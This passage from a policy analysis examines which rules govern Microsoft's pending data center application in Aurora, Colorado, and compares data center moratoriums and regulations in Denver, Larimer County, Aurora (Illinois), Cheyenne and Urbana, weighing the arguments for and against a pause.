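| Rule | Does it apply to Microsoft's project? |
|---|---|
| Moratorium | probably not |
| Water standards, zoning and noise limits from before October | yes |
| September ban on evaporative cooling | yes, if it took effect before Microsoft applied |
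| Ban on tax incentives, if the council adopts it | probably, unless the city has already signed an agreement |
| 750-foot buffer, if the council adopts it | probably not |
| Changes to general building, fire and electrical codes | yes |

The uncertainty over evaporative cooling may matter little, because Aurora Water already refuses new facilities that rely on it. The tax rule could matter more, because Colorado's protection for pending applications covers the rules for approving a development, while a rebate is a separate agreement that the city has no duty to offer. At a tax rate of 3.75 percent, refusing a 50 percent rebate would save the city $18.75 million for every $1 billion of equipment that Microsoft bought.

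The neighbors would miss the 750-foot buffer most. If Microsoft's plan meets the older standards, the city can't reject it merely for being closer than that to homes. The city can still ask for changes, and the company might agree to some to avoid a fight like the one Vantage faced.

A large enough change to Microsoft's plan, however, could turn it into a new application, which would fall under the moratorium. The company therefore has a reason to avoid major revisions, including ones that would move the building farther from homes. The city could reduce this problem by stating in writing that Microsoft will keep its place in the review if it makes changes to protect neighbors.

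The same principle helps answer Dan Bergander's question about whether this is the first of five buildings. If the October application covers only one, Microsoft would have to file again for the others. The moratorium would block those applications until at least October 2027, and the new setback would apply if it was in force by then. If the application already includes later phases, the old rules could cover them too. The site plan and the subdivision plat should show which phases it includes, so the plain summary Bergander requested could help clarify which rules apply.

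Miller wanted the state to step in because the "patchwork approach" of separate local rules was not working. In the spring, The Gazette (2026) reported that the legislature had passed neither of its competing bills, leaving the Public Utilities Commission to regulate large data centers. The commission can regulate electricity rates and supply, but not how close a building is to someone's home.

A new state law could cover projects that Aurora's rules cannot. The statute that protects pending applications limits local governments but not the legislature, so the state could require data centers already under review or in operation to meet new standards. According to Construction Owners, Senate Bill 102, the failed renewable energy bill, would also have barred discounted electricity rates for data centers and tried to stop utilities from passing infrastructure costs on to households. Its sponsors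 plan to try again in 2027, and a new law could affect Microsoft's project, depending on when the company builds and which data centers the law covers. Such a law would help with electricity costs, but a setback requirement to protect the people near 56th Avenue would need a different bill.

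## How other local governments decided

The "patchwork" that Tara Miller complained about extends well beyond Colorado. At least 100 local governments in the United States had approved data center moratoriums by late July 2026, according to *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Denver, Larimer County, Cheyenne, Urbana and the Aurora in Illinois voted on a pause before Aurora, Colorado, adopted its own.

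### Denver, Colorado

Denver's dispute began with a 180,000-square-foot center that CoreSite, a data center company based in the city, was building in Elyria-Swansea. *The data center debate comes to Denver* (Plautz, 2026) described the neighborhood as historically disadvantaged. The center would use about as much electricity as 20,000 homes, or roughly 27 megawatts by the ratio in the legislative staff's memorandum. CoreSite was building it partly to meet demand from AI, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026).

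In late February 2026, Denver council member Paul Kashmann and Mayor Mike Johnston proposed a one-year pause. Kashmann objected to data centers' size, their demand for power and water, and the vague definitions in the city's zoning laws. The council approved the moratorium unanimously on 18 May, after more than two hours of testimony from neighbors. Council president Amanda Sandoval apologized to them for the CoreSite building. "It should not have come to this," she said, according to Denver7.

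The moratorium did not stop the building that neighbors had fought, because it exempts projects that already have permits. It also exempts facilities that mainly serve telecommunications (Oladimeji, 2026, *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*). But for at least a year it blocks two more buildings that CoreSite had planned for the same campus (Bhakta, 2026, *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*).

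Denver's pause ends on 21 May 2027, and a working group is supposed to recommend rules by then. However, the council plans to take up the rules only that summer, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom*. Unless the council extends the pause, developers could file under the old code until it adopts new rules. The city used up much of its spare time by waiting until August, almost three months into the pause, to begin recruiting the working group.

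### Larimer County, Colorado

Larimer County, north of Denver, paused new data centers before anyone had applied to build one. Its zoning covers only land outside cities and towns, and its land use code did not mention data centers. Staff had noticed more inquiries from developers, according to *Larimer County extends temporary moratorium on data centers*, Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary of a county meeting.

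On 27 January 2026, the three commissioners unanimously approved a 30-day pause. They extended it in February to 25 August, and in July to 25 February 2027, for a total of almost 13 months.

On 26 October, the day the council in Aurora rejected its second moratorium, Larimer's commissioners agreed to publish draft rules. The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026) describes these main terms:

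- no data centers that draw 30 megawatts or more
- centers of 1 to 30 megawatts only in industrial zones, after a special review
- at least 1,000 feet between a data center and homes, schools, hospitals, parks or public trails
- no evaporative cooling

The county also wants at least 80 percent of the power to be renewable. It took the 30-megawatt limit from Senate Bill 102, the renewable energy bill that failed in the spring, according to Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*. The QTS center in Aurora, at 160 megawatts, is more than five times this limit. CoreSite's Denver building might fit under it, but not on its present site, which is "just steps" from homes, according to Denver7.

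In a county survey of 6,677 people, 94 percent said they would not support a data center in the county. People chose whether to take part, so the result probably overstates opposition, but it helps explain why the commissioners were comfortable with a strict draft. They plan to hold their final hearing on 11 January, which leaves 45 days to make changes before the pause ends.

Boulder County finished sooner than neighboring Larimer County. On 2 June it stopped accepting data center applications for six months, and on 10 November its commissioners voted unanimously to limit data centers to 50 kilowatts (VandenEinde, 2026, *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers*). That limit rules out anything much larger than a server room. Larimer's proposed limit is 600 times higher.

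### Aurora, Illinois

Aurora, Illinois, a suburb of Chicago, had faced years of complaints. Neighbors of CyrusOne's data center on Diehl Road called the noise from its backup generators "unlivable", according to The Real Deal's *Aurora hits pause on data centers amid noise pollution complaints* (2025). The city's code treated data centers as warehouses, so developers did not need a public hearing.

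On 25 September 2025, the council voted ten to one for a 180-day pause on new data centers, new warehouses and expansions of existing ones. Alderman Carl Franco, the only opponent, thought the council knew too little to justify such a broad measure and worried that the pause would discourage investment.

The pause exempted routine repairs and applications already on file. According to the City of Aurora's *Data Center and Warehouse Moratorium*, developers could still apply if they accepted that the city would withhold final approval until it could check the project against the new rules. Developers who had been preparing an application could also ask to proceed under the old rules because of hardship, and the council granted several of these appeals.

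Instead of refusing applications during a moratorium, a city can accept them on the condition that the developer can't later insist on the old standards. This lets staff begin their review during the pause. In a state like Colorado, where the filing date normally determines which rules apply, the city would need the developer's clear written consent to that condition.

Four senior officials, responsible for development, zoning, sustainability and law, studied other cities' rules. They also held public meetings and ran a survey. On 24 March 2026, as the pause was about to expire, the council adopted four ordinances. Most of the requirements cover only new data centers:

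| Requirement | New centers | Existing centers |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing and council approval | yes | no |
| Studies of noise, water and energy before approval | yes | no |
| Ban on evaporative cooling | yes | no |
| On-site renewable power for 25 percent of peak load, or batteries for 50 percent of it for 15 minutes | yes | no, unless they expand |
| Annual energy and water reports and noise tests | yes | yes |
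| Generator tests only on weekdays from 9 to 5, two at a time | yes | yes |

The City of Aurora's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* lists most of these terms, and Illinois Times reported the hours for generator tests.

Most developers will probably choose the batteries. A 100-megawatt site would need 25 megawatts of renewable power, and solar panels for that would take up well over 100 acres. The battery option requires only 12.5 megawatt-hours of storage, enough to supply 50 megawatts for 15 minutes. That much storage could help the grid through a brief disturbance, but the site would still need generators for a long power failure.

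The city also limits water use to 0.2, according to IPM Newsroom's *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches*. The usual unit is liters per kilowatt-hour, so the limit is a little over half of EPRI's national average of 0.36. Larimer County proposes a limit of 0.8, which it calls strict although it is more than twice that average. The county's website also wrongly describes a higher number as more efficient. Larimer's separate ban on evaporative cooling would probably save far more water than the limit.

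The hardest choice was how far noisy equipment must be from homes. Alderman Shweta Baid proposed half a mile, but the council kept the minimum at 1,500 feet for rooftop chillers and 1,000 feet for equipment on the ground. In the Daily Herald's *Aurora restricts where new data centers can be built*, the city's zoning administrator, John Curley, said that even these shorter distances left few places for a new data center unless a developer demolished existing buildings.

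### Cheyenne, Wyoming

Much more development was at stake in Cheyenne, where no single building set off the debate. The city already had more than a dozen data centers, and some estimates put the number of possible new ones at 40 to 70, WyoFile reported. Projects planned in the region could need two or three times as much electricity as all of Wyoming used.

In June 2026, the city council rejected a one-year moratorium 8 to 1 after about five hours of public comment. Only its sponsor, Mark Moody, voted for it. About a dozen union workers spoke against the pause. Matthew Miles, a pipefitter, said Meta's project had let local workers come home after years of traveling to other states for jobs. He said a pause would send companies elsewhere.

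The council also had reassuring figures on water. Data centers used 1.48 percent of the city's supply, and planned projects would raise that to 3 percent. The share was already about five times that of Aurora, Colorado, but officials had more than ten years of data and saw no strain on the system. Michelle Cobb, a resident, wanted a "big buffer zone" between data centers and neighborhoods, a concern the water figures did not address.

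Several members who voted no still wanted the industry to contribute more to Cheyenne. Larry Wolfe called the companies' contributions "chump change" for them. The vote produced neither a pause nor new rules, so the city would have to negotiate for larger contributions.

### Urbana, Ohio

Urbana's council reversed its decision on a data center moratorium in two weeks. Thor Equities, a New York real estate company, wanted to build a $1 billion data center at the edge of the small city, about a mile and a half from Cedar Bog, a wetland known for its rare diversity of plants and animals. The council voted down a moratorium five to two on 17 February 2026, then approved the same proposal six to one on 3 March, so at least four members switched sides.

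Between the votes, nearly 8,000 people signed a petition against the project in about a week, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council approves moratorium to suspend progress on data center project*. Council members asked for another vote, and the city's law director, Mark Feinstein, used his authority to put the measure back on the agenda. Thor's representatives came to the March meeting and promised that residents' electricity and water costs would not rise. Council members asked why they had not come sooner.

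The 12-month pause covers new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet, and it stopped Thor's project. Thor was still "considering" the development in early March, according to Springfield News-Sun's *Urbana neighbors, Cedar Bog advocates push back against data center*, so it may have had no application for the law to protect.

The Urbana City Council acted before its one-year moratorium ended. In June 2026 it unanimously repealed a 2025 zoning change that had allowed data centers in its light manufacturing district, as Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* reported. Restoring an old code is much faster than writing a new one. The repeal also means that Thor can't simply wait for the moratorium to expire.

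### The six cases side by side

| | Trigger | Vote on a pause | Length | Exemptions | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | CoreSite building | unanimous, May 2026 | one year | permitted projects, telecommunications | working group; no new rules |
| Larimer County | inquiries; no application | 3–0 in January 2026, then two extensions | about 13 months in all | none needed for pending projects | strict draft; final hearing in January |
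| Aurora, Illinois | noise from CyrusOne | 10–1, September 2025 | 180 days, plus a 30-day extension | filed applications, repairs, hardship cases | detailed rules since March 2026 |
| Cheyenne | many proposals | rejected 8–1, June 2026 | one year proposed | not applicable | no pause |
| Urbana | Thor Equities project | rejected 5–2, then adopted 6–1 | 12 months | existing centers, small buildings | repeal of the zoning that allowed data centers |
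| Aurora, Colorado | general concern, then Trident | rejected 6–5 in August and again in October; adopted in November | through September 2027 | accepted applications | council considering a 750-foot buffer |

A different data center set off each of the disputes in Denver, Urbana and Aurora, Illinois, and another drove the later votes in Aurora, Colorado. Only Urbana's moratorium stopped the project that prompted it. CyrusOne's center in Aurora, Illinois, was already running, CoreSite's in Denver was under construction, and Aurora, Colorado, was already reviewing Trident. Residents usually notice a data center when they can see it, hear it or read about a specific plan, and by then a pause is often too late to affect it.

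Urbana and Aurora, Colorado, both rejected a moratorium before adopting one, but Urbana reversed its decision in two weeks and Aurora took 15. Urbana's moratorium could stop a pending project, so a vote for it had an immediate effect, while Aurora's might stop only later projects.

The results also depended on how many data centers a place already had. Larimer County had no applications and drafted a ban on large centers, and Urbana had none of Thor's tax revenue to lose when it closed its manufacturing district to data centers. Aurora, Illinois, already had five centers and chose to regulate new ones. A few cases can't establish a rule, but developers have more reason to fear a pause in a place with no data centers than in one that already depends on them.

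Larimer County's repeated extensions are not unusual. Lexington, Kentucky, adopted a moratorium in June 2026 and extended it in October for another year, according to the city's *Data Centers in Lexington*. Jefferson County, west of Denver, extended its own until March. These governments were slow partly because they had few existing rules to work from. News From The States reported that the closest definition to "data center" in Jefferson County's zoning policy is almost 50 years old.

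### The case for a moratorium

A moratorium gives officials time to write rules before more applications arrive under the old ones. The case for one is strongest where the existing code gives officials almost no control. In Aurora, Illinois, for example, a developer could get approval for a data center as if it were a warehouse. Many Colorado cities may have a similar problem, since 71 percent have no specific rules for data centers, according to Denver's figures.

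There is a case for a short pause even when officials are unsure how many harmful projects it would prevent, because a delayed data center can still open a year later, while a badly placed one can trouble its neighbors for decades. The case for repeated extensions is weaker, because each one adds to the delay and officials should need less and less time to finish their work.

### The case against

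Brookings argues that moratoriums are "not a complete solution", though it does not reject them. A pause can quiet opposition for a while without giving anyone better information. Brookings wants governments to use the time to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring legislators, companies and residents together. It also argues that a local pause will not slow the industry's national growth, because companies will look for computing power elsewhere.

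The second point matters less to a city council than to Congress. People in Elyria-Swansea wanted relief from a building beside their homes, and they could get it even if the company put the same building in an industrial area elsewhere.

Business and union critics focus on lost income. *Proposed Chicago data center pause has taxpayer implications* (Talamonti, 2026) reported an industry advocate's claim that Chicago would lose property taxes, union jobs and investment under a pause. In Denver, an electricians' union official said the CoreSite project could provide ten years of wages for its members. The moratorium exempted the building under construction, so the work at risk was on the two later buildings.

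Patrick Skarr, a spokesman for a developer in Naperville, Illinois, argued that the city did not need a pause. He agreed that neighboring Aurora, Illinois, had little legal power to reject data centers or put conditions on them, but Naperville had changed its zoning in 2023 and could already do both. Skarr was defending a project, but his distinction between the two cities is sound. A council that can reject a bad application on its merits risks less by continuing to accept applications while it improves its rules. However, it may be unable to require a distance or noise limit that its code doesn't yet contain.

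Some cities try to write rules while still accepting applications. Columbus, Ohio, chose to do this in July 2026 despite residents' demands for a ban, according to WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026). This approach avoids the drawbacks of a pause but works well only if the council moves quickly. Columbus residents were already asking for stronger penalties and for rules on electricity and air quality, which would take longer to write.

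Whether officials accept a moratorium can depend on its exemptions. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in 2026, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. However, a moratorium can be nearly useless if it exempts most of the projects that people want to stop.

### How the arguments held up in Aurora, Illinois

Aurora, Illinois, is the best test among these cases because its moratorium has ended and detailed rules have replaced it. The moratorium gave the city time to write rules, which was its main promise. The city had no standards for data centers in September 2025 and had four ordinances six months later. The 180-day deadline probably helped, because the council adopted the ordinances just as it expired.

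The city could have written the same ordinances without a pause, but developers could then have kept filing under the warehouse rules for six months. This was a real risk. One developer submitted two applications just before the moratorium began, according to Daily Herald's *Aurora adopted a data center moratorium. Will other cities follow suit?*

The city also did much of what Brookings recommends. Staff gathered information and asked residents for their views, and data centers, including existing ones, must now report their energy and water use, which should make the next dispute easier to judge. Still, most of the 17 people who spoke on the night of the vote opposed more data centers, according to The Voice's *Aurora approves new, first-of-its kind regulations on data center development*. Aurora's experience gives some support to Michelle Aldrich, a Cheyenne council member who had doubted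 that a year's pause would make skeptics more comfortable.

The pause's greatest weakness was that it came late. When it began, the city had five data center buildings, had approved five more that were still unfinished, and had just received two applications. Of the new standards, only the reporting and testing requirements apply to the first ten buildings. The number of data centers could therefore double before the strictest rules applied to any of them.

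The pause's effect on investment is harder to judge. Tracey Vacek, the city's planning director, told IPM Newsroom that the rules had not kept new data centers from coming. But she named only one company, Edged, which had agreed to install electric car chargers, and the article's total of ten data centers matches the number built or in development before the rules. However, Curley said few sites remained, so developers may still be interested in Aurora but have nowhere to build.

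If the rules do keep data centers out, any financial loss will come from the 1,000- and 1,500-foot distances, not the six-month pause. The pause probably cost little. The five existing data centers paid a little over $1.9 million in property taxes in 2024, Mayor John Laesch said in the Daily Herald's *Aurora, West Chicago compare notes on success of data center moratoriums*. That averages about $380,000 each, so delaying a similar center by six months would postpone roughly $190,000. A larger center would pay more, and the estimate leaves out other taxes and construction wages, but work could continue on the five buildings the city had already approved.

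Some developers may have gone to neighboring suburbs. In August 2026, West Chicago's mayor described an "explosion" of inquiries. The city had adopted its own moratorium in July. Demand was rising across the region, though, so Aurora's rules may not have caused the inquiries.

The people whose complaints led to the new rules gained the least from them. Laura Evans, who lives near the CyrusOne center, said on the night the council adopted the rules that she could hear the center's chiller fans even in the shower, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers*. The limits on generator testing may help her a little, but they don't apply to the fans, which run all day.

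Relief from the fan noise depends on CyrusOne's construction work, which began before the city wrote its rules. In June 2026, the company started removing temporary sound walls around the chillers on one building to make room for permanent ones, but it did not begin installing the new panels until late July or August. Neighbors may have had less protection during the hottest weeks, when chillers run hardest. The company was still installing sound equipment on 3 September, almost a year after the moratorium began, according to *Data Centers*, CyrusOne's page of updates for residents.
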